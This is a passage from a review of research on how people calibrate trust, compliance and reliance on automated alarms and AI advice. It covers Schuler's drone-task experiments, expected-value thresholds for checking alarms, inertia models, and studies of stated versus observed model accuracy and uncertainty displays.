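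Participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability correlated with their trust in it, and their trust correlated with their reliance on it, but their beliefs and their reliance were not closely related. Bryant infers that beliefs affect trust, which in turn affects reliance. Correlations alone cannot prove that order, but they suggest that changing what someone believes about an aid will not always change how they use it.

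Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016), in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*, studied operators with several aids at once. They note that earlier research found that people tend to trust or distrust a whole system instead of judging each component separately. That would distort what operators learn from experience. If three drones are right 95% of the time and a fourth is right 55% of the time, their average is 85%. An operator who trusted all four at that average would underrate each of the good drones by 10 points and overrate the bad one by 30. A separate figure for each drone might correct this, so information could help someone who supervises many aids more than someone who supervises one. Schuler reports that performance in this experiment was better with more reliable automation, and Du and colleagues report that people who knew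 the drones' overall accuracy also did better.

Lehman's (2019) master's thesis at Old Dominion University, *The Effects of Automation Transparency and Reliability on Task Shedding*, found more support for an effect of reliability than for an effect of information. Participants did a simulated military surveillance job and could hand a task over to automation, which Lehman calls task shedding. Each participant worked with automation of either high or low reliability, and with three different amounts of information about how it worked. Participants trusted the more reliable automation more, but the additional information made no difference to their trust.

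The design makes this result more convincing. Lehman varied reliability between people and information within each person, the reverse of Du and colleagues' design. This gave information the statistical advantage that reliability had in the drone experiment, yet reliability still had the larger effect.

But Lehman's result concerns only trust. Neither reliability nor information had a significant effect on how often or how soon participants handed over the task. They preferred to keep control even when the automation was highly reliable and keeping control made them run out of time. Lehman suggests that the main task may also have kept them too busy to use anything beyond the automation's recommendation. The information was also of a different kind, since it explained how the automation worked instead of stating how often it was right. Someone can understand how a system reaches its recommendations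 without knowing whether 60% or 90% of them are correct.

The answer can depend on the level of reliability. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) had 18 graduate students search baggage X-rays for weapons with an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each student used both an ordinary alarm, with the messages "Danger" and "Safe", and a graded one, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. Neither reliability nor alarm type had a significant effect on average, but their interaction was significant.

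With the ordinary alarm, the students' ability to tell weapons from harmless objects rose from a *d′* of about 1.8 with the 70% aid to about 2.8 with the 90% aid. With the graded alarm and the 90% aid, *d′* was only 1.9, lower than the aid would have achieved alone. At 90% reliability, the type of alarm made about as much difference as raising reliability from 70% to 90% did with the ordinary alarm. At 70% and 80%, the type of alarm made no significant difference.

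It is hard to see why the extra messages hurt performance so much. With the 90% aid, they appeared on only about 16 of every 100 images. Someone who guessed blindly on those 16 and followed the aid on the rest would have reached a *d′* of about 2.4. The students must also have rejected many of the confident messages, which meant the same in both displays. There were six people at each level of reliability, so a few unusual participants could account for the result. Zhou also told all the students how reliable their aid was, so the experiment compares ways of presenting information and cannot show how reliability affects people who are not told about it.

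### Described and experienced reliability

Crossing reliability with information still leaves out a third factor, whether people can find out when the aid was wrong. People often choose differently when they learn about a risk from a description than when they learn about it from experience, even when the odds are the same. Psychologists who study decisions call this the description–experience gap. In experiments with gambles, people typically give a rare outcome more weight when they read about it than when they have to discover it through repeated trials.

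Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, examined this distinction for automated phishing warnings. A user can learn how reliable such warnings are from an explicit statement or by using them. In an earlier conference abstract with a similar title, Chen, Xiong and colleagues pointed out that most research had varied reliability only through experience, and that people usually perceived it inaccurately. They planned to compare described and experienced reliability directly by measuring how each affected people's trust, their compliance with warnings and the quality of their decisions.

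*Human Trust in Automation in a Phishing Context* describes the design that separates the influences most fully. The researchers varied the reliability of an aid that identified phishing emails, whether users knew its reliability, and whether they received feedback on their choices. That gives four situations in which reliability could affect behaviour:

| | Feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|
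| Knows the reliability | The stated figure and the aid's record | The stated figure |
| Does not know the reliability | The aid's record | Only the user's own impression of each email |

Users in the last cell, who have neither information nor feedback, can still notice some of the aid's mistakes, such as flagging an email from a colleague they spoke to a minute ago. If reliability affects these users at all, it must be through their own ability to spot such mistakes. This should be easier with obvious emails than with difficult ones, and the researchers also varied the difficulty of the task. They also compared aids that tended to give false alarms with aids that tended to miss phishing emails.

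In both Michigan experiments, participants in every group found out after each decision whether they were right. Schuler's uninformed group had only the aid's record, and the informed groups had the record and a stated figure. Neither experiment had a group with only a stated figure. Schuler's ranking of the two influences therefore applies, at most, to operators who get feedback after every decision.

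### When each influence should be stronger

Without feedback, the information should usually have the larger effect. Operators who never learn whether an alarm was true cannot adjust to the aid's actual reliability, unless they catch its mistakes unaided. But operators who cross-check the aid learn something about its reliability from each check. Those who distrust it and check often will discover if it is better than they thought, while those who follow it blindly may never find out that it is worse. A stated reliability figure therefore has the most influence, and a false one is most dangerous, when it persuades operators to stop checking.

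Length of use also matters, measured in alarms rather than hours. If an operator gives a stated PPV as much weight as 20 real alarms, experience will match that weight in less than an hour in the drone task, but only after 20 months with an alarm that sounds once a month. The initial description can therefore remain the main influence for a long time when an aid is rarely used or newly installed. With frequent alarms and prompt feedback, the aid's record should soon have more influence than the description, unless reliability changes and operators learn of the change from a new announcement before it appears in the record.

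Du and colleagues' data are consistent with this for alarms. The average difference in compliance between formats fell from 13 to 7 points over a block, while the difference between aids grew. But for silences, the formats differed as much in the second half as in the first.

The reason may be that silences take much longer to learn about. For the two aids in that experiment, an operator would need to see the outcomes of about 16 alarms before the difference in PPV was twice the typical sampling error. For the difference in NPV, it would take more than 80 silences. In each block, participants saw 18 or 24 alarms and 26 or 32 silences. That was roughly enough to judge the alarms but far too few to judge the silences, so for silences they had to depend on the information on the screen.

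This imbalance is likely to be greater in the workplace. A technician who responds to a false alarm soon finds that nothing is wrong, but a missed fault may go unnoticed for weeks, and the technician may never connect it with the alarm system's failure to sound. The technician also responds to alarms only when they sound, whereas the system is silent almost all the time. Experience is therefore a poorer substitute for information about misses than for information about false alarms, even when both kinds of information are equally accurate. The advantage of information about misses should be smaller when an aid misses many faults with immediate and obvious consequences, because operators will then learn about the misses without being told.

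## Why do clearly good and clearly bad systems provoke larger changes?

Schuler also concluded from the same two experiments that people were more likely to adjust their behaviour when they perceived the aid as clearly good or clearly bad. Neither experiment tested this directly, because one used a single aid and the other used only two. An earlier experiment in the dissertation offers a better test, because five groups worked with five different aids and nobody received likelihood information.

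Operators probably adjust their dependence more when an aid is clearly good or clearly bad because a wrong response to such an aid loses them more, and they can discover the mistake sooner. Calculating the size of these differences requires knowing what operators gain or lose from each response to an alarm.

### When to follow, check or ignore an alarm

Schuler's dissertation describes a model by X. Jessie Yang, who supervised the work. The model identifies the response with the highest expected value, meaning the one that would earn the most on average over many alarms.

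Suppose that a correct decision earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 2, and a check loses 1 because the operator neglects other work. A check always reveals the truth, so checking earns 1 point per alarm whatever the PPV. Complying without checking earns 2 × PPV − 2 × (1 − PPV) points on average, which exceeds 1 only if the PPV is above 75%. Ignoring the alarm earns the negative of that amount, which exceeds 1 only if the PPV is below 25%. The operator should therefore comply with every alarm if more than 75% are true, ignore every alarm if fewer than 25% are true, and check every alarm if the share is in between.

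These are the thresholds in Schuler's own illustration, which assumes that hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections all matter equally and that a check costs half the value of a hit. Other payoffs move the thresholds:

- Checking is better than ignoring if PPV > cost of a check / (value of a hit + cost of a miss).
- Checking is better than complying if PPV < 1 − cost of a check / (value of a correct rejection + cost of a false alarm).

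A check helps only when the operator would otherwise have been wrong, so it is worthwhile only if such errors are common or serious enough. If a check deducted 0.4 points in the example, it would be worthwhile at any PPV between 10% and 90%. If it deducted 2 points or more, it would never be worthwhile, and the operator should switch directly from ignoring alarms to complying with them at a PPV of 50%. The same reasoning applies to silences, with the NPV in place of the PPV.

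Schuler adds that between the thresholds the operator should comply at a rate that matches the PPV. An operator reaches this rate by checking every alarm and acting on the true ones, not by guessing, as in probability matching. With a PPV of 50%, someone who complied blindly at that rate would only break even, while someone who checked every alarm would earn 1 point per alarm.

When checking is not worthwhile, the best policy can leave nothing to the operator's judgement. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) gives an example in which a sensor reports whether a container of milk is empty and needs cleaning. Given the costs and probabilities in the example, the control room operator should start cleaning after every alert, even one they suspect is false. An operator who follows every alarm may therefore look complacent but be doing the right thing.

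### Why checking did not pay in the drone task

Participants in the Michigan drone task can earn up to 5 detection points per trial. On average, complying with an alarm earns about 5 × PPV points and ignoring it earns about 5 × (1 − PPV), so complying is better than ignoring only when PPV is above 50%. Checking earns 5 points minus whatever the participant loses in tracking.

Schuler's estimate of that loss, 3.97 points, comes from the 12,500 trials of the experiment with five aids. At that loss, checking is better than ignoring only if the PPV is above 79%, and better than complying only if it is below 21%. No aid can meet both conditions, so checking is never the best choice. Even at a PPV of 50%, where a check prevents the most errors, it gains only 2.5 points, less than the 3.97 it loses.

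The estimate compares trials with and without checks, so it may be too high if weaker trackers checked more often. Practice also inflates it, because participants checked more and tracked worse at the beginning. But checking declined slowly, and the rates in each quarter of the session suggest that practice accounts for no more than about 0.2 points.

An overestimate of how many points checking loses would matter most for aids near the middle of the range. Checking is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.9 points when alarms are right 18% of the time, or less than 2.3 points when they are right 46% of the time. If checking actually lost 2 points, participants whose alarms were right 46% or 57% of the time should have checked every alarm.

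Schuler's calculation also omits the deduction for slow reports, so every hit counts as a full 5 points. A participant who complies with a true alarm after one second earns 4.5 points, which raises the switch point from 50% to 53%. A two-second delay raises it to 56%. This is so close to a PPV of 57% that it hardly matters whether a participant complies with such an aid's alarms or ignores them.

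### How much is at stake, and how soon it shows

The five aids differed only in how common threats were. The table shows what participants could gain by choosing the better of the two blind responses over the worse one, assuming that checking is not worthwhile and that every hit earns 5 points. The last column gives a rough estimate of how many alarms they would need to see to tell which response is better.

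| PPV | Better response | Alarms in the session | Gain per alarm | Gain over the session | Alarms needed to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | Ignore | 44 | 3.2 points | 140 points | 10 |
| 33% | Ignore | 48 | 1.7 points | 80 points | 36 |
| 46% | Ignore | 52 | 0.4 points | 20 points | 680 |
| 57% | Comply | 56 | 0.7 points | 40 points | 200 |
| 67% | Comply | 60 | 1.7 points | 100 points | 36 |

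With the 18% aid, 36 of the 44 alarms are false. A participant who ignores them all earns 180 points, while one who complies with them all earns 40. With the 46% aid, the difference between ignoring and complying is only 20 points, in a session where participants in that group averaged about 1,000. Decision researchers call this a flat maximum, meaning that quite different policies earn almost the same amount, so the score gives people little reason to prefer one to another.

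The number of alarms needed depends on how much a sample varies by chance. If an aid's alarms are right half the time, the share of true alarms among *n* alarms will typically differ from 50% by about 0.5/√*n*. For the aid's actual PPV to differ from 50% by twice that amount, *n* has to be about 1/(PPV − 0.5)². People may act on weaker evidence, but the aids differ so much that the exact standard hardly matters. Participants heard between 11 and 15 alarms in each quarter of the session, so they could recognise the 18% aid as poor within the first quarter and judge the 33% and 67% aids during the third. For the other two aids, even the whole session was far too short.

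Someone with an ambiguous aid thus has less reason to change and less evidence to act on. However, a comparison between the first quarter and the last can miss very fast learning. If participants with the worst aid recognise that it is unreliable after ten alarms, they make part of their adjustment within the first quarter.

### What the five groups did

Schuler randomly assigned 125 students to the five aids, 25 to each. The group with the 67% aid is essentially the uninformed group that Schuler later compared with people who knew the predictive values. These are the average responses to alarms in the first and last quarters:

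| PPV | Blind compliance | Blind rejection | Cross-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

Whether blind compliance rose or fell depended on the aid. It fell by 20 and 14 points in the two groups with the poorest alarms and rose by 14, 23 and 20 points in the others. Schuler found a significant interaction between PPV and quarter (p < 0.001), so these differences in direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

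That interaction does not show that the changes were larger for clearer aids. The 46% aid was the most ambiguous and, consistent with the claim, tied with the 33% aid for the smallest change in compliance. But the largest change came with the 57% aid, which was almost as ambiguous. The 33% and 67% aids were equally far from the switch point, yet compliance changed by 14 points with the 33% aid and 20 points with the 67% aid.

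Compliance is also only one of three responses. Across all three, at least 28% of responses changed type with the 18% aid, and at least 23%, 20%, 25% and 21% did with the other aids, in order of PPV. The worst aid produced the most movement and the most ambiguous one the least, but with 25 people per group and the large individual differences Schuler reports, chance could easily produce gaps of this size.

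The speed of the changes fits the calculation better. Blind rejection in the 18% group rose from 8% to 31% by the second quarter and then only to 36%. In the 33% group it rose steadily, from 5% to 13%, 19% and 28%. In the 46% group it never exceeded 6%. This ordering of the groups roughly matches how soon participants in each could have learned that ignoring the alarms was better. Schuler had predicted faster adaptation to the most and least reliable aids, and the prediction seems right for the least reliable one.

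Trust ratings show no comparable pattern. Average trust was 48 out of 100 in both the first and last quarters with the 18% aid, and it fell by 8 points with the 33% and 46% aids. But these ratings also covered the aids' silences, which were most often correct with the 18% aid.

### Why compliance rose with a mediocre aid

The large change with the 57% aid makes more sense if participants were learning to leave the photographs alone and concentrate on tracking, as well as learning about the alarms. The share of time they spent on the tracking display rose by 4 or 5 percentage points in every group, however good the aid was, and tracking scores rose too.

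People who stop checking alarms must either comply with them or reject them. Those with the 57% and 67% aids almost always complied. With the 46% aid, checking fell by 20 points, while compliance rose by about 14 and rejection by 5, although rejection would have earned slightly more. Participants seem to have complied by default unless they had a strong reason to disbelieve the alarms. In the two groups that had such a reason, checking fell by only 7 and 9 points, and participants mainly switched from blindly obeying alarms to blindly rejecting them.

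A rise in compliance is therefore weak evidence that people have recognised an aid as good, because they may only have become less willing to check it. This also applies to Du and colleagues' experiment, in which compliance rose among people who knew the better aid's predictive values.

Schuler suggests that the 46% group checked so much because the aid's performance seemed ambiguous. Ambiguity may well encourage checking, but it does not explain this group's behaviour very well. In the first quarter, its members heard about 13 alarms and checked 85% of them, while the 57% group heard about 14 and checked 65%. Nobody could have learned the difference between those two aids from so few alarms. The 46% group also checked 81% of silences then, more than any other group, although 87% of its silences were right. Perhaps this group happened to include more people who like to check everything.

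Some of the apparent reaction to a clearly bad aid may also have been a reaction to the rarity of threats. Schuler lowered the PPV by making threats rarer, so only 10 of the 100 trials contained a threat in the 18% group, compared with 50 in the 67% group. A participant in the 18% group could ignore the aid, never report a threat and still be right 90% of the time. That policy counts as rejecting every alarm and relying on every silence, but it requires no opinion about the aid.

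The same problem affects the scores. The 18% and 33% groups scored significantly higher than the other three. Schuler attributes this partly to better strategies, but these groups also had an easier task. If everyone had used the best blind policy, the 18% group would have earned about 113 detection points per quarter and the other groups between 85 and 100. Participants also lost no time points for correctly reporting nothing, which favoured groups with few threats.

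### Clearly good silences

None of the five aids had clearly good alarms, since the best PPV was only 67%. Evidence about the good end of the range has to come from the silences, most of which were correct in every group.

| NPV | Blind reliance, first → last quarter | People relying on at least 90% of silences, first → last quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | 47% → 66% | 6 → 15 |
| 92% | 42% → 62% | 1 → 14 |
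| 87% | 17% → 33% | 1 → 6 |
| 82% | 45% → 61% | 3 → 7 |
| 75% | 29% → 40% | 1 → 3 |

The experiment's strongest support for the claim comes from changes in how much people relied on the aids. Average reliance rose by 19 or 20 points with the two best aids, 16 points with the next two and 11 points with the worst. These differences are small, but the pattern is clearer in the number of people who settled on relying on the aid almost every time. That number rose by 22 among the 50 people with the two best aids and by 11 among the 75 people with the other three, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance.

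The payoffs explain only part of this. By Schuler's estimate of the points lost by checking, relying on the aid's silence instead of checking gains about 3.8 points with an NPV of 96% and 2.7 points with an NPV of 75%. Everyone, including people with the worst aid, therefore had a good reason to stop checking silences. But people with the worst aid experienced ten misses during the session, while the 96% group experienced two. If misses worry operators more than false alarms do, as several experiments suggest, a few more misses could keep people checking even when checking loses points.

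The evidence on silences has the same weakness as the evidence on alarms, because the groups with the most reliable silences also had the fewest threats. Someone who has seen one threat in ten trials may stop looking for threats without considering the aid. Separating the two explanations would require changing the predictive values by varying the detector's accuracy while keeping the number of threats constant.

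### Individuals who settle on one response

A group average can change gradually even when individuals change suddenly. In the last quarter of the five-aid experiment, 74 of the 125 participants used an extreme strategy for alarms, giving the same response at least 90% of the time. Checking was the most common, used by 45 people, down from 59 in the first quarter. Another 20 people complied with nearly every alarm, and nine ignored nearly every one. Most people who complied or ignored without checking had settled on the better of these two responses for their aid, since all nine who ignored alarms had the 18% or 33% aid and 15 of the 20 who complied had the 57% or 67% aid.

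Researchers have long known about both gradual and all-or-nothing responses to alarms. Schuler reports that in a study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), just under 10% of participants adopted an extreme strategy, ignoring alarms that were true 25% of the time and following alarms that were true 75% of the time. Compared with an extreme strategy, probability matching causes the most extra mistakes at these two PPVs. With a PPV of 75%, matching leads to one more mistake in every eight alarms than following them all. At 57%, it leads to only about one more in 16. People who match therefore have most to gain from changing when an aid is fairly clearly good or bad, though not when it is almost perfect, because matching is then nearly the same as always following.

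Bliss (2003) counted the participants in seven earlier experiments who followed every alarm or ignored every alarm. According to Schuler, people were much more likely to follow every alarm when they could not check the alarms. Some people ignored every alarm, but only when no more than half of the alarms were true. The expected-value model predicts this if all outcomes matter equally.

In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang (2023) tracked each participant's strategy over a session of the drone task. The 41 participants received no likelihood information and worked with an aid whose alarms were right 70% of the time and whose silences were right 84% of the time.

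| | Trials 1–25 | 26–50 | 51–75 | 76–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average blind compliance | 29% | 42% | 53% | 54% |
| Complied blindly with more than 90% of alarms | 4 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| Complied blindly with fewer than 10% | 19 | 16 | 14 | 15 |
| Average blind reliance | 44% | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| Relied blindly on more than 90% of silences | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Relied blindly on fewer than 10% | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 |

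By the last quarter, 31 of the 41 participants complied blindly with almost all alarms or almost none, even though the averages moved towards 70% and 84%, as they would if participants were slowly learning to match the aid's reliability. The standard deviation of compliance was 46 percentage points. The maximum for a group averaging 54% is about 50 points, which would require everyone to comply either always or never. Schuler and Yang's count of people who almost never complied blindly includes those who checked every alarm, so people in this group were not necessarily ignoring the alarms.

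Schuler and Yang anticipated the dissertation's claim when they discussed these results. They observed that more people adopted the extreme strategy of always following the aid when it was clearly performing well, during its silences, than when its performance was less clear, during its alarms. At the end, 20 people always followed the silences and 16 always followed the alarms, up from 8 and 4 at the beginning, so both groups grew by 12. Average compliance rose by 25 points and average reliance by 21, so if anything people changed slightly more in response to alarms, the less reliable signal. More people always followed the clearly good silences throughout, but experience did not change responses to silences more than responses to alarms.

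### How sudden switches add up to a straight line

Schuler's meta-analysis fitted straight lines to the relationship between PPV and compliance, with blind compliance rising by 7.4 points for every 10 points of PPV over the whole range. If people respond more strongly to clear cases, one might expect a curve instead. Both findings can hold if different people switch at different levels of PPV.

Suppose a quarter of operators check every alarm, whatever its reliability. Each of the others complies with every alarm if the PPV is above a personal threshold and with none if it is below, and these thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. At a PPV of 40%, 40% of this second group will comply, which is 30% of all operators. At a PPV of 60%, 45% of all operators will comply. Average compliance therefore rises by 7.5 points for every 10 points of PPV, almost exactly as in the meta-analysis, although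 no individual responds gradually.

People could reasonably have different switch points even when an experimenter gives them all the same payoffs. In the drone task, missing a threat earns nothing, but a participant may dislike it as much as losing 5 points. For that person, the switch point falls from 50% to 33%, because 5 / (5 + 5 + 5) = 1/3. Someone who instead dislikes acting on a false alarm that much has a switch point of 67%. The first participant would be right, by their own standards, to comply with the 46% aid, which may be why so few people in that group ignored its alarms. People who lose less by looking away, perhaps because they are good at tracking, will also keep checking over a wider range.

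Whether an aid is "clearly good" also depends on the person's switch point. An aid with a PPV of 57% is ambiguous for someone who switches at 50%, but clearly good for someone who switches at 33%. A group average can therefore hide the effect even if every individual responds faster to aids far from their own switch point. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to estimate each person's switch point, for example by giving the same person several aids, and then see whether an aid's distance from that point predicts how quickly the person's dependence changes.

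Real switch points are probably not spread evenly. If most people's are near the middle, average compliance will follow an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends. This would fit Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, where compliance levelled off above a PPV of 70%. On such a curve, replacing a clearly good aid with an even better one changes compliance very little. The claim that clear cases provoke larger changes is plausible only for people who start out undecided and then move towards following or ignoring the aid.

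### Inertia

The explanation so far is that people have little reason to change when an aid is ambiguous. They may also need a certain amount of reason before they change at all. Gao and Lee (2006) built a mathematical model with such a threshold in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*. In the model, an operator can let automation control a process or control it manually, so "reliance" means using automation in general rather than responding to an aid's silence.

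In the model, the operator's preference for automation is trust in the automation minus confidence in their own ability. If the operator can see accurately how well both perform, the preference changes at each step as follows:

new preference = (1 − *s*) × old preference + *s* × (automation's capability − operator's capability) + random variation

This resembles the delta rule for learning reliability. The parameter *s*, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly new experience replaces old, so a lower value means more inertia. The model adds a threshold, θ, so an operator using automation switches to manual control only when the preference falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above +θ.

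Gao and Lee used *s* = 0.5 and θ = 0.27. Suppose an operator starts with a preference of 0.3 for automation, which then becomes much worse than manual control (a difference of −0.8). Without random variation, the preference falls to −0.25 after one step and −0.53 after two, and the operator switches. If the automation is only slightly worse (a difference of −0.1), the preference falls to 0.1, then to 0, and settles near −0.1. It never reaches the threshold, so only random variation can make the operator switch. In this model, operators therefore switch quickly and completely when a system is clearly bad, but may not switch for some time when it is only slightly bad.

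Gao and Lee compared the model with data from an earlier experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurising plant. Each person completed 38 four-minute trials over three days. In some trials, faults of increasing size affected either the automation or manual control. Participants usually spent a whole trial in one mode, and more of them abandoned the automation as its faults grew. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in the data, depending on the condition.

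This good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gao and Lee fitted some of the model's values to these same data and chose a threshold that would reproduce the all-or-nothing behaviour they had seen. The results show that inertia and a threshold are enough to produce such behaviour, but another mechanism might also produce it.

The model also produces an S-shaped curve for groups. When trust and self-confidence are equal, simulated operators use automation about 61% of the time, because the model includes a slight bias towards it. When trust exceeds self-confidence by a moderate 0.5, they use it about 95% of the time, and doubling the difference to 1 adds less than 5 percentage points.

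In Gao and Lee's simulation of automation that failed and then recovered, operators who could observe its performance while using manual control started to use it again. Those who could observe it only while using it were much less likely to find out that it had recovered, and tended to stay with manual control. A clearly bad period can therefore have a lasting effect on use, even after the automation recovers. This should matter less in the drone task, because participants received feedback after every trial.

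An alternative model has no threshold. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) simulates people choosing between an automated search aid, which points towards the target immediately but is right only 70% of the time, and a human commander, who is always right but takes five seconds to answer. The simulated person recalls how similar choices turned out, giving more weight to recent and frequent cases, and picks the option with the shorter expected search time. Because memory is noisy, the simulated person picks an option only slightly more often if it is only slightly better.

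In this model, people should respond in proportion to small changes instead of waiting for large ones. When Lebiere and colleagues added a few random failures, lowering the aid's reliability from 70% to about 63%, the simulated people chose the commander 8 to 12 percentage points more often. When the same number of extra failures was concentrated in the first third of the session, use of the commander rose by a further 7 to 9 points. These tests had no human participants, but the prediction is worth testing on them. If it is right, operators may come to regard an aid as clearly bad because it fails early, even if it fails no more often over the whole session than another aid.

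## Do people respond to AI advice in the same way?

In many newer experiments, a machine learning model or chatbot recommends an answer, and the user decides whether to adopt it. Before chatbots became common, researchers had begun to compare a model's stated accuracy with its actual record, using models that gave only yes-or-no predictions.

### Stated accuracy and the model's record

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people recruited online to predict the outcomes of 40 real speed dates. Participants read about a person and their date, guessed whether the person wanted to see the date again, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. They received no feedback on individual dates, but halfway through, a screen showed how often they and the model had been right about the first 20.

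In the first experiment, each of the 1,994 participants read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, or saw no accuracy figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, and the model was correct for 80% of the first 20 dates. Yin and colleagues measured how often participants switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Unlike a simple agreement rate, this measure excludes cases where participants would have given the same answer anyway.

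Before the feedback, a single summary of 20 cases, participants who saw a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% switched more often than those who saw 60%, 70% or no figure. Stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching before the feedback and 1.4% after it, so the feedback removed most of the influence of stated accuracy.

Agreement with the model nevertheless rose in every group, even among people who had expected 90% or 95% accuracy and then learned that it had scored 80%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to participants comparing the model's performance with their own. Fewer than 4% had done as well as the model. Hutchinson and colleagues' participants also seemed to compare the model with themselves.

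The second experiment (757 people) used stated accuracies of 60% and 90%, and a model that was right about either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates. After participants learned that the model had scored 55%, the stated accuracy no longer had a significant effect. After they learned that it had scored 100%, those told 60% still switched less often than those told 90%.

Participants had equally good reason to discard the wrong figure in both cases. A model that is truly 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer of 20 predictions right less than once in 10,000 attempts, and a 60% accurate model would get all 20 right about as rarely. The difference resembles that in the experiments with false statements about automation, where only the pessimistic figure had a lasting effect on people's perceptions.

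But a third experiment (1,042 people) makes this contrast less certain. With stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, the stated accuracy still affected participants after they learned that the model had scored 55%, perhaps because the two figures were further apart. The experiment also isolated the effect of the model's record by showing everyone the same predictions in the second half. How often participants switched still depended on whether the model had scored 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half, whichever accuracy they had been told.

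Stating a model's accuracy can sometimes increase people's trust in it, even when the accuracy is low. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of deception detection, any stated accuracy increased people's trust in the model's predictions, even a figure of 50%. Explaining the 50% as a frequency removed almost all of this increase. By contrast, Yin and colleagues' participants responded to a stated accuracy of 60% much as they did to no stated accuracy.

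### Adding the model's confidence in each case

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and also showed them the model's confidence, its estimated chance that each prediction was right. The stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, the model scored 55% or 95% in the first half, and its confidence stayed either between 50% and 80% or between 80% and 100%.

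The table shows the effect of the higher level of each factor in the second half, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Confidence | Stated accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the predictions were right | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agreement with the model | No clear effect | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Switching to the model's answer | No clear effect | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Self-reported trust | No clear effect | 0.10 (uncertain) | 0.77 |

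Observed accuracy affected switching about four times as much as stated accuracy did. Only a small part of this difference arose because observed accuracy varied more, by 40 percentage points compared with 30. A higher stated accuracy increased switching only when the model had done well in the first half.

The displayed confidence affected participants' belief in the predictions but did not clearly affect their decisions. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may switch to a prediction only when their belief in it passes some threshold, so a moderate change in belief can leave their decisions the same. They also suspect that participants used the displayed confidence as a starting point when rating their belief, because both were numbers between 0 and 1.

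The study's design gave the model's confidence scores little chance to influence decisions. Each participant saw only high scores or only low to moderate ones, so the scores worked much like a second figure for overall accuracy and did little to show which predictions deserved doubt. Even the lower scores were at least 50%, which in a yes-or-no task still favours the model's answer for someone with no firm opinion. Participants' own first guesses were right only 54% of the time in the first half and 63% in the second.

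*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also found that participants were reliably more confident in their own decisions when the AI system's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

### How AI advice differs from an alarm

An operator can only accept or reject an alarm, but someone who receives a numerical estimate can also move part of the way towards it. If a buyer thinks a house is worth $200,000 and an AI system estimates $300,000, the buyer can settle on $250,000. If the true price is $260,000, this compromise is closer than either estimate. Compromising is often sensible with estimates, but probability matching, the nearest equivalent with alarms, usually is not.

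A chatbot also answers nearly every question, so compliance and reliance are hard to tell apart. The closest thing to a miss is an answer that leaves out something important, and the user may have no sign that anything is missing.

Accuracy also varies by subject. Suppose a chatbot answers 95% of geography questions and 60% of tax questions correctly, and four in five of its users' questions are about geography and the rest are about tax. Its overall accuracy is 88%, which greatly overstates its accuracy for someone who asks only about tax. The drone aid's overall accuracy was misleading in the same way, but it had only two kinds of output, while a chatbot can cover thousands of subjects.

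Finally, users often have to judge a chatbot's confidence from its tone and may never learn whether an answer was right, whereas participants in the drone task found out within seconds.

### Uncertainty from chance and from gaps in knowledge

An estimate can be uncertain because the outcome itself varies (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has seen too few similar cases (epistemic uncertainty). *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this distinction affects how far people follow AI advice about house prices.

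In the first of two experiments, 80 people estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw a price range from a simulated AI system and revised their estimates. The displayed uncertainty ranged from 3% to 90%, and the researchers attributed it to chance for one group and to gaps in the model's knowledge for the other. They measured dependence by the weight of advice, which is how far a participant moved toward the middle of the AI's range, divided by the distance between that midpoint and the first estimate. For example, a participant who moved from $200,000 to $250,000 after seeing a range with a midpoint of $300,000 would have a weight of 0.5.

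People gave AI advice less weight when it was more uncertain, but the source of the uncertainty made no significant difference. When a person's first estimate fell outside the AI's range, Holstein and colleagues' statistical model gives a weight of about 0.87 at 3% uncertainty. At 90% uncertainty, it gives about 0.57 if the uncertainty came from chance and 0.42 if it came from gaps in knowledge. When the first estimate was inside the range, people moved only about 30% of the way to the middle of it, and the amount of uncertainty hardly mattered.

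It was reasonable to follow uncertain advice less, because it was less accurate. The researchers placed the middle of each range further from the true price as the displayed uncertainty increased, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of displayed uncertainty from the effect of actual error.

In the second experiment, another 80 people each priced 16 apartments. One group saw only a range, and the other also saw separate ratings of the two kinds of uncertainty, from very low to very high. The two groups gave the advice similar average weights, 0.48 and 0.45. In the second group, the average weight fell from 0.88 when both ratings were very low to 0.18 when both were very high. The median in the most uncertain case was zero, so at least half of the responses ignored the advice.

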